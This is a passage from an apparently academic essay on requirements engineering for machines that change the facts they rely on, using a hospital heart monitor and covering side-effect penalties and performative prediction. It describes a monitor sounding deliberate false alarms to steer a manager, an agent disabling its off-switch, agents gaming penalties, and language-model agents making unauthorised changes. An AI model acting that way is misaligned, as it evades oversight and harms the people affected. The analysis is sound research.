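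An engineer can respond by adding people's reactions to the model. If the model includes a rule that nurses leave the area after twenty false alarms in a night, the check will show that the monitor can force W to fail by buzzing. But the engineer must know about the reaction beforehand and state it as a rule without exceptions, and few human reactions are that regular.

The alternative is to work with probabilities. Suppose each false alarm has a 1 per cent chance of making the nurses stop staying near the buzzer for the rest of the night. After 100 false alarms, the chance that they are still there is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. That chance never reaches zero, so a monitor that gives 100 false alarms still counts as non-conflicting. A stricter rule could require the chance to stay above 95 per cent, which would allow at most five false alarms a night.

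Bloem and colleagues describe synthesis methods that treat the environment as random in this way and maximise the probability of success. They warn that a controller that does well in a random environment may still fail in a hostile one. The 1 per cent figure would itself be a domain assumption, and Lucas's objection applies to it if the hospital measured it with a different monitor.

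## Turning an assumption into a requirement

An assumption-preserving monitor leaves the nurses able to stay within earshot, but the hospital needs a nurse to actually be there. If the monitor can change where the nurses are, the engineer can stop treating their presence as a fact and start asking for it. The statement then moves from the indicative mood to the optative. The procedure has three steps:

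1. Divide the domain assumptions W into W0, the facts out of the machine's reach, and W1, the facts within it.
2. Add W1 to the requirements.
3. Look for a new specification S′ which, together with W0, entails both R and W1:

W0, S′ ⊢ R ∧ W1

If S′ keeps all the rules of S and adds more, the engineer can reuse the earlier proof that R follows from W0, W1 and S. The only new step is to deduce W1 from W0 and S′. That deduction must not assume W1, or the argument would be circular.

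### A monitor that works too well

Suppose a ward has two nurses at night, and one of them always stays at the nurses' station. The hospital installs the monitor, and for a year the buzzer sounds every time a heart stops and at no other time. The ward manager concludes that one nurse is enough and cuts the other post. The remaining nurse spends 20 minutes of every hour on rounds at the far end of the ward, so for a third of the night nobody would hear the buzzer.

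W0 includes the fact that a stopped heart makes no sound, because the monitor's buzzing cannot change it. The assumption that a nurse is always near enough to hear the buzzing goes into W1, because the monitor, by working well, helped make it false.

The engineer now needs an S′ that keeps a nurse within earshot. But W0 contains only a fact about hearts and nothing that connects the buzzer with where nurses go, so no specification can meet the new requirement until somebody changes the equipment.

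Suppose the hospital gives the nurses badges that the monitor can detect, and lets the monitor page an on-call nurse elsewhere in the building. The engineer can then also use the facts that the monitor detects a badge exactly when a nurse is within earshot and that a paged nurse arrives within two minutes. If S′ requires the monitor to page whenever it has detected no badge for 10 seconds, the ward is never without a nurse for more than 130 seconds. This is weaker than "always", so R has to become weaker too. The buzzer must keep sounding until someone comes, and a nurse will hear it within 130 seconds.

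However, the night nurse still goes on rounds every hour, so the monitor pages the on-call nurse about eight times in an eight-hour night, usually when there is no emergency. The on-call nurse might well stop hurrying. The machine can therefore also affect whether "A paged nurse arrives within two minutes" is true, so that fact belongs in W1. The engineer has to repeat the split for every fact that the new design introduces.

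### Ensuring a fact and not causing its failure

The new requirement can take two forms. In the ensure form, the machine shall ensure that W1 holds. In the do-not-cause form, the machine shall not itself cause W1 to fail.

| What happens | Ensure form | Do-not-cause form |
|---|---|---|
| Flu keeps the only night nurse at home | The monitor must get another nurse | The monitor may do nothing |
| The nurse wants to take a break outside | The monitor must prevent the break or find cover | The monitor may do nothing |
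| The manager cuts a post because the alarms are reliable | The monitor must prevent the cut or make up for it | It depends on what counts as causing |

The ensure form can allow the machine to manage the nurses, and paging them is a mild example. A monitor with access to the rota could cancel their breaks, and one connected to the doors could lock the last nurse in. Even the original monitor, which can only buzz, could sound a few false alarms a month to keep the manager from trusting it enough to cut a nursing post. These false alarms would not violate R, because R requires a warning when a heart stops but does not forbid warnings at other times.

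The do-not-cause form has the opposite fault. If the night nurse is at home with flu when a patient's heart stops, the monitor can detect that nobody is near, sound the buzzer anyway instead of using the pager, and still meet the requirement, because it did not cause the nurse's absence.

The do-not-cause form also leaves a gap in the deduction, because W1 can still fail for other reasons. To fill the gap, the engineer can add the fact that W1 would hold if the machine did nothing. If W1 would hold without the machine's actions, and those actions do not make it fail, then W1 holds. The machine's actions cannot affect the added fact, because it describes only what would happen if the machine did nothing. The hospital can also look for evidence of this fact in wards that have no monitor.

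The requirement still has to define what counts as doing nothing. It could mean that the hospital never bought the monitor, in which case the manager would have kept both nurses. But if it means that the monitor is installed and never buzzes, the manager may take the silence as good news and cut a post anyway.

The staff cut is a harder case. It would not have happened without the monitor, so under a simple counterfactual test the monitor caused it. The do-not-cause form of the requirement would then forbid the monitor to be reliable. One could reply that the manager caused the cut by deciding on it, but exempting effects that result from people's decisions would also exempt a machine that emails the manager to recommend cutting a post.

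Alexander Turner, an AI safety researcher, describes this trade-off in an essay on his website, turntrout. If an agent is penalized for everything that would not have happened without it, it has a reason to restrain other people, which Turner calls being clingy. If it is penalized only for its own acts, it can avoid the penalty by getting people to do the harm for it. Turner doubts that any concise solution can avoid difficult value judgements about which kinds of influence are acceptable. The ward example supports his view, since most people would allow the monitor to be reliable but forbid the email, although both work through the manager's decision.

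### Who should be responsible for the fact

One way to make these judgements is to decide beforehand who is responsible for W1. *The Anatomy of Software Requirements* (Meyer, Bruel and colleagues, 2019) includes such decisions among the requirements. It defines a role as a component's full or partial responsibility for a behaviour or task. The component may be a person, an organisation or a piece of software.

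In the ward, the monitor has better information than the manager, because it can detect that nobody is near at three in the morning, when the manager is asleep. But the manager has the authority to set the rota and can weigh a nurse's need for a break against the risk to patients, and the nurses can argue with a manager. It therefore seems better to make the manager responsible for ensuring W1 and to have the monitor report whenever W1 fails. This arrangement assumes that someone will act on the reports, so the engineer has again replaced one assumption about people with another, though a missed report is easier to notice than a nurse's absence.

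Giving the monitor a duty to report also means that its failure to report can count as a cause of harm. *AUDITA* (2026), a method for tracing harm to its causes in groups of AI agents, counts an omission as a cause where an agent had a duty to act. Its account of causation comes from a legal test under which a cause is a necessary part of a set of conditions that actually held and were together sufficient for the result.

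This legal test differs from the simple counterfactual test when several machines contribute. Suppose a street can carry 300 cars an hour, and two navigation apps each send 400. If either app stopped, the street would still be jammed, so on the counterfactual test neither app caused the jam. On the legal test both did, because each app's 400 cars were enough to jam the street without the other's. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) compares definitions of harm that differ in a similar way. Some depend on whether a decision caused the harm, and others on whether the person would have been better off without the decision. A do-not-cause requirement for machines that act in large numbers needs a causal test, because otherwise each machine could be excused on the grounds that the others would have caused the harm anyway.

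### Meyer's classification

Bertrand Meyer has proposed a place in the requirements document for facts that a system both relies on and affects. His *A standard plan for modern requirements* (2021) divides the document into four books, on the project, the environment, the goals and the system. The environment book has chapters for four kinds of property. Most of the examples below come from the 2019 paper.

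| Kind | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint | The environment imposes it on the project or system | Bank transfers over €10,000 need authorisation |
| Assumption | Developers take it for granted to make the system easier to build | Trains at a level crossing travel at no more than 400 km/h |
| Effect | The system brings it about in the environment | A heating system changes the temperature of a room |
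| Invariant | The system both relies on it and must respect it | A factory stays between –30 and +50 degrees Celsius |

The presence of a nurse within earshot would be an invariant. This is better than a single list of facts because the document then records that the monitor must preserve a condition it relies on. To write the chapter on effects, the engineer also has to consider how the system will change its surroundings.

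But the classification does not settle whether the machine must ensure the fact or only avoid causing its failure. In Meyer and colleagues' explanation of the factory example, the system may assume it starts within the temperature range and must only avoid causing overheating or over-cooling. *UOOR* (2025), which presents an object-oriented way of writing requirements, defines invariants as environment properties that the system must maintain, which sounds like a requirement to ensure them. If a heatwave heats the factory to 52 degrees, only the *UOOR* definition requires the system to cool it.

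In an ordinary program, the difference rarely matters. One invariant in *UOOR* is that a library book is always exactly one of available, on hold, borrowed or due. If only the library's software can change the book's record, the software can ensure the invariant just by never breaking it. A ward is different because managers, nurses and illnesses can change who is within earshot without going through the monitor.

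The engineer must also know which chapter a fact belongs in. Before the staff cut, the engineer could reasonably have listed the nurse's presence under assumptions, along with the speed of trains. Meyer's plan has a place to record effects, but the engineer has to foresee them without its help.

### Penalties for side effects

AI researchers have tried to define "do not cause" mathematically, so that a machine could avoid unwanted side effects without anyone listing them. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, work with agents that learn by collecting rewards. They subtract a penalty from the reward, based on how far the present state s has moved from a baseline state s′. Relative reachability measures that distance by the states x that have become harder to reach:

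d(s; s′) = (1/N) Σₓ max(Reach(s′; x) − Reach(s; x), 0)

N is the number of possible states. Reach(s; x) runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the agent can get from s to x more reliably and quickly. If four states are all fully reachable from the baseline and breaking a vase makes one of them unreachable, the distance is 1/4. Breaking more vases makes more states unreachable and increases the penalty. An older measure depended only on whether the agent could return to the baseline, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases was no higher than for breaking one.

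The choice of baseline matters as much as the formula. Krakovna and colleagues compare three in small simulated worlds made of squares.

| Baseline | The state of the world... | Known failure |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | when the agent began | The agent takes a sushi dish off a conveyor belt before a customer can eat it |
| Inaction | if the agent had never acted | The agent saves a vase from falling off a belt, collects its reward, and puts the vase back to break |
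| Stepwise inaction | if the agent had skipped only its latest action | The agent escapes the penalty for effects that come later |

A ward monitor with the starting-state baseline would have a reason to oppose any change to the rota, including changes it didn't cause. The stepwise inaction baseline did best in the tests, once the comparison covered how the world would develop after each action and after doing nothing.

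Even so, doing nothing can be a poor baseline. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. If it does nothing, the car crashes, so the agent is not penalized for spilling coffee in the car. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a 2021 blog post by Kosoy that offers another baseline for judging performance, an agent that always hands the decision to a human. A human driver would stay on the road, so the spilt coffee would count against the agent.

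Attainable utility preservation, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaces reachable states with a set of auxiliary goals:

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most that the agent could expect to achieve on goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. The agent then maximises

R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

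where R is here the reward for the task, λ sets how cautious the agent is, and Scale keeps the penalty in proportion. Gains in ability count as well as losses. If only losses counted, an agent could avoid being switched off at no cost, since staying on makes it better able to achieve almost any goal. The auxiliary goals need not resemble what people want. In a test where the agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, five randomly generated goals were enough.

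Delayed effects cause trouble here too. In one test, an agent has two steps to disable its off-switch. With a discount of 0.996 a step, staying on forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. If the agent waits one step, it can still disable the switch at the next, so waiting is worth 249. The penalty for disabling the switch now is the difference between these values, which is only 1. It would be 250 if the comparison were with being switched off. An agent passed this test if it simulated nine steps ahead, compared the result with doing nothing, and counted gains in ability as well as losses. To penalise a monitor for the staff cut, a simulation would have to run for a year and predict the manager's decision.

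### Definitions since 2025

Both penalties protect what the agent itself could do. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes this point and argues for giving a limit on harm to the people affected priority over the agent's task. The agent's abilities are a poor guide to the nurses' situation, since a monitor can put its buzzer in the same states whether the ward has one nurse or two.

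*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) instead measures a bystander's influence as empowerment, the amount of information that a person's actions carry about what happens next. If a bystander is equally likely to choose any of four moves, each leading to a different outcome, their empowerment is 2 bits. If an assistant's actions make all four moves lead to the same outcome, it is 0. An assistant disempowers the bystander if the bystander's total empowerment over time is lower than it would have been with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random.

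Assistants trained to increase one user's empowerment in simulated grids with movable boxes disempowered a bystander in 27 to 96 per cent of the grids, depending on the conditions. The rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective even when the layout stayed the same, so a shortage of space alone does not explain the disempowerment.

This measure would detect one abuse of the ensure form, because a nurse locked in by the monitor has less influence even though W1 is true. It would not detect a nurse who freely wanders out of earshot, so a hospital would need both the measure and W1. The bystanders in these experiments also never adapt to the assistant, whereas the staff cut happened because a manager adapted.

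*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) extends the attainable-utility penalty to agents that are uncertain about the state of the world, and ranks it above the task so that no task reward can outweigh it. In the one-step version of the penalty, the baseline is the world as it is. If Nayebi's penalty used that baseline in a ward where shifts change without the agent's involvement, the agent could lower the penalty by stopping the shift change, as in the sushi example.

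*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) allows any set of scoring programs to replace the auxiliary goals. Its method raises λ after a failure and lowers it after safe actions, which keeps the long-run failure rate within a chosen target. This guarantee holds only if enough caution eventually prevents the failures. That assumption suits failures that the machine causes, but a more cautious monitor cannot fix a shortage of nurses caused by flu.

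Researchers who test language-model agents often check permissions instead of using counterfactuals. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) defines collateral damage as every change an agent makes that the user did not authorise. In one of its 201 office tasks, a user asks the agent to move a meeting, and the agent also sends unrequested invitations to people outside the company.

Eleven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which are no longer the latest, made unauthorised changes in 15.2 per cent of all runs and 12.8 per cent of runs that met the user's goal. Much of this came from ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question first. Without those requests, 4.1 per cent of successful runs still included an unauthorised change. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) studies this combination of success and unauthorised changes in coding agents and calls it "harmful success".

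A permission check is easier to carry out than a counterfactual one because it needs only a record of what the agent did. However, it measures only whether the agent stayed within its instructions, not what followed from them. It would therefore miss the staff cut, because the hospital authorised every buzz that led to it.

Penalties can reduce harm among language-model agents, but they can also make the agents less useful. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents can do each other favours that may harm an absent team. A penalty cut the share of risky favours that did harm from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent, while the share of requests that agents granted fell from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent. The experiment also tested feedback that identified which piece of code had broken another team's tests, and the results suggest that this can help agents keep granting favours more safely. For the ward, this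 supports reporting failures of W1 as they occur instead of only penalising the monitor.

### Objections to the reclassification

One objection is that W0 may be too weak to entail anything useful. This was true of the original monitor, and better equipment helped only by adding assumptions about people. The objection is weaker when W1 is physical. For example, a factory's control system can cool the building using facts about heat and fans that do not depend on anyone's habits.

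For facts about people, the do-not-cause form requires less of W0. For example, W1 for a petrol station's pricing software is that stations undercut each other. The software cannot ensure this, since it does not set its rivals' prices. But its specification could require it to wait a day before matching a rival's cut, which would give the rival a reason to make one. In small German markets, margins rose only where every station had adopted the software, so one station following such a rule might have kept prices down, although nobody has tested this. That station would bear the cost, so its owner has little reason to ask for the rule, and a regulator would probably have to impose it.

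Another objection is that protecting present facts can block changes people want. The hospital may have bought the monitor so that one nurse could look after the ward. It may also give every nurse a pager that repeats the alarm, so that nobody needs to stay near the buzzer. Requiring the monitor to keep a nurse within earshot would then no longer protect anyone. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that penalising every difference in what an agent could achieve, rather than only losses, can similarly impede desirable changes.

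The engineer can reduce this problem by recording why each fact is in W1. The nurse's presence matters only because R depends on it, so the requirement can lapse once the hospital shows that R follows in some other way. Somebody other than the machine should make that decision, since a machine that could release itself from W1 would have little reason to comply with it. The machine could still influence the people who decide, and a persuasive machine might find it easier to get their consent than to keep a nurse on the ward.

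The remaining objection is that a list of protected facts is never complete. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which is about insuring AI agents' actions, counts a side effect only if it changes something that a contract designates, such as a ledger, a database or a legal commitment. A change to a hospital ward's staffing would not count unless someone had thought to include staffing in the contract.

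The gaps can be hard to anticipate. *Task Success Is Not Enough* ignores actions that only read information, which seems reasonable because reading normally changes nothing. But *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) tests agents in settings where reading an item permanently prevents changes to it. The paper reports no known earlier benchmark in which a read affected what an agent could do later.

Listing acceptable outcomes is no easier than listing protected facts. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) argues that identifying even one safe outcome can take a great deal of information, and that the list also needs alternatives in case the first cannot be attained. If each safe outcome has a one in ten chance of being attainable, the agent will have to go through ten of them on average to find one it can attain.

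Attainable utility preservation was meant to make lists unnecessary, and its success in a test with five random goals is encouraging. But the agent in that test moved a crate around a small grid, where almost any goal depends on being able to move the crate. Random goals are much less likely to depend on whether a nurse can hear a buzzer.

An incomplete list is still better than none, because the engineer can at least protect the facts already written down in W for the satisfaction argument. The list misses facts that nobody noticed the argument depended on, and facts that matter to people the argument leaves out, such as the nurse who lost a job. To find these, the hospital has to ask the people on the ward what has changed since the monitor arrived.

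## Describing how the environment responds to the machine

A hospital may find out how nurses respond to the monitor by asking staff what has changed since it arrived. The engineer might then write that response down as a fact: "if the monitor gives n false alarms in a night, the chance that the nurses still stay within earshot is 0.99ⁿ". This would replace "a nurse is always within earshot", which the monitor can make false by buzzing for no reason. False alarms cannot make the new statement false, because it already covers any number of them.

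This proposal keeps the separation between facts and requirements but changes what the facts say. Write W(S) for what would be true of the environment if the machine behaved as S prescribes. The engineer then looks for a specification with

W(S), S ⊢ R

W(S) can differ from one specification to the next, but the rule that leads from S to W(S) has to hold regardless of the machine. I will call this rule the response function. An engineer who knows it can establish the facts before choosing the machine. For the traffic lights on the side road, the response function would give the number of cars that each setting attracts.

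Jackson and Zave already used this form for one fact about the turnstile, when they described what the lock does if the machine's signals alternate. The proposal uses the same form for facts about people.

### Forecasts that stay true after publication

Social scientists met the problem in the 1940s, when they asked whether a published forecast can be correct if people change their behaviour when they hear it. Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election polls the same year, answered that it can if the forecaster allows for the reaction.

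Let P be the published forecast and F(P) the result after people have heard it. A public forecast is correct if F(P) = P. Grunberg and Modigliani used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to show that a correct forecast exists if F is continuous and bounded, as Palacio-Vera (2023) summarises in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*. If the forecast is a single percentage, F(0) cannot be below 0 and F(100) cannot be above 100, so a continuous F(P) must equal P for some P from 0 to 100.

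According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, some of Simon's voters prefer to vote for the underdog. Suppose a candidate would get 60 per cent with no poll, and loses half a point for every point by which a published poll puts her above 50. If the pollster publishes 60, she gets 55 and the poll is wrong, but if the pollster publishes 56.7, she loses 3.3 points and the poll is right. If voters instead like to back a winner, and she gains half a point for every point above 50, the correct forecast is 70.

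In the second case, the poll is accurate even though it added ten points to her vote, so a forecast can influence people and still come true. If the bandwagon effect were stronger, there could be two correct forecasts, one in which she wins and one in which she loses, and a pollster who chose which one to publish would be deciding the election.

Palacio-Vera points out that, to find the right number, Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know F, including how far people will believe the forecast, and may never learn it. His model relaxes this requirement by letting people revise expectations that turn out wrong. If a correct private forecast is possible and enough people do the opposite of what they expect others to do, as drivers avoiding a jam might, a correct public forecast is also possible, even when the forecaster does not know how widely people believe it.

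A correct public forecast is less certain to exist when it concerns probabilities. Jordan (1980) found in *On the Predictability of Economic Events* that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

### Performative prediction

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) brought the idea into machine learning. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. For example, if a bank predicts that a customer is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, the rate makes default more likely.

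The paper's central concept is the distribution map, a function from the deployed model to the data the world then produces. θ denotes the model's parameters, and D(θ) denotes the resulting data. The distribution map is a response function in the sense used above, with the model in place of S.

A developer might want a model to be performatively stable or performatively optimal. Both properties depend on the model's expected loss, where loss measures how wrong the predictions are. A model is performatively stable if, with the data it produces held fixed, no other model has a lower expected loss on that data. Retraining a stable model on its own data therefore gives the same model back. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower expected loss when each model is evaluated on the data it produces itself.

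Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. Each coin is marked +1 or −1. The model predicts that a coin marked +1 lands heads with probability ½ + θ. The true probability is ½ + μ + εθ, where μ is the base effect of the mark and ε is the strength of the feedback from the prediction. For a coin marked −1, the terms after ½ are subtracted instead of added. The loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the result, which counts as 1 for heads and 0 for tails.

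Take μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.25. A model is stable when its prediction matches the true probability, so θ = 0.1 + 0.25θ, which gives θ = 0.1/0.75, or about 0.133. To find the optimal model, one writes the expected loss of each model on its own data:

¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²

This is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.1/0.5 = 0.2.

| Model | θ | Predicted chance of heads | Actual chance once deployed | Expected loss |
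|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on coins that no model has influenced | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.625 | 0.2350 |
| Stable | 0.133 | 0.633 | 0.633 | 0.2322 |
| Optimal | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.2300 |

The optimal model predicts a 0.70 chance of heads but brings about a 0.65 chance. Its loss is still lower than the stable model's, because a coin with a 0.65 chance of heads is easier to predict than one with a 0.633 chance. The error in the prediction adds 0.0025 to the loss, but the more predictable coin removes about 0.0047. An engineer would choose the stable model to get true statements about the environment, or the optimal model if only a low loss mattered.

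Retraining finds the stable model here. Starting from θ = 0.1, the next values are 0.125, 0.131 and 0.133, and each step is a quarter of the one before. Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version. Let ε be the most that the data can move for each unit of change in the parameters, measured by how much probability has to shift and how far. Let γ be the least curvature of the loss, and β the fastest that its slope can change as the parameters or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. The distance therefore shrinks every time, and retraining converges to a single stable model, if εβ/γ is below 1, which is the same as

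ε < γ/β

This requires that people not react too strongly to small changes in the model. Under similar conditions, the stable and optimal models are also close to each other.

If people react abruptly, there may be no stable model. In another of the paper's examples, the model predicts a number between 0 and 1. The outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least ½ and 1 otherwise. Retraining on the latest outcome makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

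### Results from 2026

Abrupt reactions are common because people often act on a prediction only when it crosses a threshold. Doctors may treat a patient whose risk is above a cut-off, and some American schools offer extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating is below a set level. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, therefore dropped every restriction on the distribution map. They note that finding a single stable model, even where one exists, can be as hard as a class of problems that includes computing equilibria of games, so they let the developer choose at random among several models.

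A no-regret algorithm updates its model each round, and over time its average loss becomes no worse than that of the best single model chosen with hindsight. Farina and Perdomo prove that if a developer picks at random among all the models such an algorithm has deployed, the mixture is stable, however people respond. The same holds for several learners at once, such as competing navigation apps. A related guarantee covers people who respond to the whole history of past models.

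In the example with no stable model, the predictions settle close to ½ if the model is retrained on all past outcomes instead of only the latest one. The first seven predictions are 0, 1, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖ and ½, and the outcomes keep alternating between 0 and 1. No fixed prediction would have done better on those outcomes. But because each outcome is either 0 or 1, a forecast of ½ gives an engineer very little to use in a satisfaction argument.

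Farina and Perdomo acknowledge that earlier research found cases in which stable models have the highest possible loss. The coin is such a case if the mark has no base effect and the feedback is 0.8. Retraining then leads to θ = 0, where the model predicts ½ for every coin and its loss is 0.25. Every other value of θ between −0.5 and 0.5 gives a lower loss. At θ = 0.5, the model predicts heads with certainty, heads comes up 90 per cent of the time, and the loss is 0.1.

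Each deployment intervenes in people's lives, so the number required to reach stability matters. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives a method for which this number grows roughly as d log(1/e), where d is the number of parameters and e is the permitted error. Reducing the error from 1/100 to 1/10,000 only doubles the number of deployments. With the general no-regret method, the same reduction can multiply the number required for the guarantee by ten thousand. Farina and Perdomo also prove that, when the permitted error is small, no method can do much better in the worst case. If people respond weakly and smoothly, the developer can average the mixture into one stable model.

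This is a large saving for a model with ten parameters, but it helps much less for a neural network with billions. The method also assumes that the loss is convex in the parameters, which is false of neural networks. In *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023) had already proved that retraining can converge for neural networks, by assuming that people respond to the predictions and not to the parameters behind them. But their proof needed a stricter limit on how sharply the data may change.

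In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) asks what retraining converges to when the feedback is strong. His example is a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and shows videos with high predictions more prominently. Watch time then depends partly on the video's quality, which the model does not influence, and partly on the prediction.

Suppose a video's watch time equals its quality plus twice its predicted watch time. With ordinary retraining, the predictions grow without limit. Hardt adds a penalty on large predictions, a standard technique called regularisation. With a penalty of suitable size, each new prediction is one fifth of the latest watch time. The table shows this for two videos, starting from predictions that strongly favour the worse one.

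| Round | Prediction for the better video (quality 3) | Prediction for the worse video (quality 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 4.20 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 1.88 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.58 |
| Limit | 1.00 | 0.33 |

By the fourth round, the model ranks the videos correctly even though the feedback is stronger than the signal, but people end up watching for five times as long as predicted. Hardt says that only the ranking survives, so an engineer could rely on this model to identify the better video but not to predict how long anyone will watch.

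The ranking depends on the feedback being equally strong for both videos. Under Hardt's formula for unequal feedback, with the same penalty, a video of quality 3 that gains nothing from being promoted settles at 0.6. A video of quality 2 whose watch time rises by three times the prediction settles at 1, so the platform ranks it higher. Retraining can therefore favour whatever people are easiest to steer towards. Hardt's result also assumes an invariant fact, because it requires some part of the outcome to be independent of the model.

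The same mathematics applies to language models trained partly on text from earlier models. If a tenth of each round's training text is new human text and the rest comes from the latest model, the gap between the model and human text shrinks by a tenth each round. If developers keep all the old text and add new text in the same proportions, the gap still closes, but halving it each time eventually takes about a thousand times as many rounds as had gone before.

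### Stable predictions that harm patients

None of these results concerns whether people are better off, because the loss measures only how good the predictions are. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that using an accurate prediction model in medicine can harm patients.

Their example is a hospital that gives radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer. Because of the side effects, it decides to treat only those likely to live longest. A model uses the tumour's growth rate to predict whether a patient will survive six months, and patients with fast-growing tumours generally do worse. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws the treatment from the patients who benefit from it.

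The paper gives no patient numbers for this example, so suppose there are 100 patients with each kind of tumour. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive for six months with radiotherapy and 20 without it. Of those with slow-growing tumours, 70 survive for six months either way. The hospital treats anyone whose predicted chance of survival is above 50 per cent.

| Who gets radiotherapy | Survivors, fast-growing | Survivors, slow-growing | Total of 200 |
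|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, as before the model | 40 | 70 | 110 |
| Those the model selects (slow-growing) | 20 | 70 | 90 |
| Only those with fast-growing tumours | 40 | 70 | 110 |

Using the model causes twenty more deaths within six months, yet its discrimination, a common measure of performance, rises from 0.65 before use to 0.75 afterwards. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher prediction than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. It rises because the two patient groups' outcomes are now further apart.

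The model's calibration does get worse, because it predicted 40 per cent survival for patients of whom only 20 per cent now survive. A hospital that noticed might retrain the model, which would then predict 20 and 70 per cent. Those predictions would be exactly right, but the same patients would still go without treatment, and further retraining would leave the harmful model unchanged.

It is also performatively optimal, with an expected squared loss of 0.185. To get the fast-growing group treated, a model would have to predict more than 50 per cent for patients whose chance is only 40 per cent, and its loss would be about 0.23. As with the coin, a model scores better by making outcomes more predictable, and outcomes are easier to predict for patients who go untreated. Having the lowest loss is a poor guide to which model is better for this hospital, although *Dissecting Performative Prediction*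 (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls the optimal model typically more desirable for that reason.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model is useless for deciding on treatment if it is well calibrated both before and after it comes into use. If its predictions are still right after doctors have acted on them, either the doctors treated everyone as they would have anyway, or their changes to treatment had no effect.

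A hospital that monitors only a model's accuracy might also make the opposite mistake and withdraw a model that is helping patients. Suppose a model distinguishes patients with a 30 per cent risk of a heart attack from others with a 10 per cent risk, and doctors give the higher-risk patients a drug that lowers their risk to 10 per cent. Both groups now have the same risk, so the model's predictions no longer show who is more likely to have a heart attack, and its measured accuracy falls.

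These theorems cover a simple setting, with one yes-or-no feature and a hospital that used to treat either everybody or nobody, but the lesson for the engineer does not depend on those details. R is about survival, so the response function has to describe how survival changes with the treatment, and describing the model's own data accurately is not enough. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend models that predict the outcome under each treatment. They recommend testing a model, ideally, with a trial that gives it to some carers at random and compares their patients' outcomes with those of the other carers' patients.

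### Learning how people respond

A trial of that kind is an experiment on patients, and the proposal makes such experiments hard to avoid. To learn how nurses would respond to 100 false alarms a night, someone has to observe nurses who get that many, or infer the response from something similar. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that a developer can check whether a model is stable using that model's own data, but has to explore the entire distribution map to find the optimal model. In the town with the traffic lights, exploring caused a queue at each setting that turned out to be too short.

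Hardt shows that when the response is linear, two rounds of retraining are enough to measure the strength of the feedback. With the coin, a developer who starts from θ = 0 gets 0.1 and then 0.125. The second change is a quarter of the first, so the feedback is 0.25, and the developer can go straight to the stable value of 0.1/0.75. This works because the developer already knows that the response is linear. Two observations in a quiet week could not reveal a threshold, such as nurses putting up with ten false alarms and walking away at the eleventh.

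Acting on a prediction can also stop people from getting the evidence needed to test it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical rule for ECMO, a scarce treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Under the rule, doctors do not offer ECMO to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10 per cent, which might exclude people who have had a stem-cell transplant. If the technology improves enough to save some of the excluded patients, nobody finds out, because none of them receives it.

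This can happen even when the prediction does no harm. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes prophecies that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. A patient who would have died anyway may die after doctors withdraw treatment because of the prediction. The prediction was right and did the patient no harm, but the death looks the same in the records as one that treatment would have prevented.

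*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and looking for patients whom doctors treated despite a predicted poor outcome. Both would help, but such cases become rarer as more hospitals follow the model. A hospital could keep generating them by ignoring the model for a small random share of patients, if it could justify doing so to those patients.

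### When the response itself changes

Everything so far treats the response function as fixed. Perdomo and colleagues say explicitly that deploying the same model at two different times must produce the same data. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe the basic set-up as one without memory, in which the environment always reacts as if the model were the first one deployed.

Because nurses remember past alarms, a month of false ones may lead them to ignore a new monitor that would have kept them at the station if it had come first. The machine can therefore also change the response function, "If the monitor gives n false alarms, the nurses respond so", and Lucas's warning about holding behaviour fixed applies to it as it did to the original fact.

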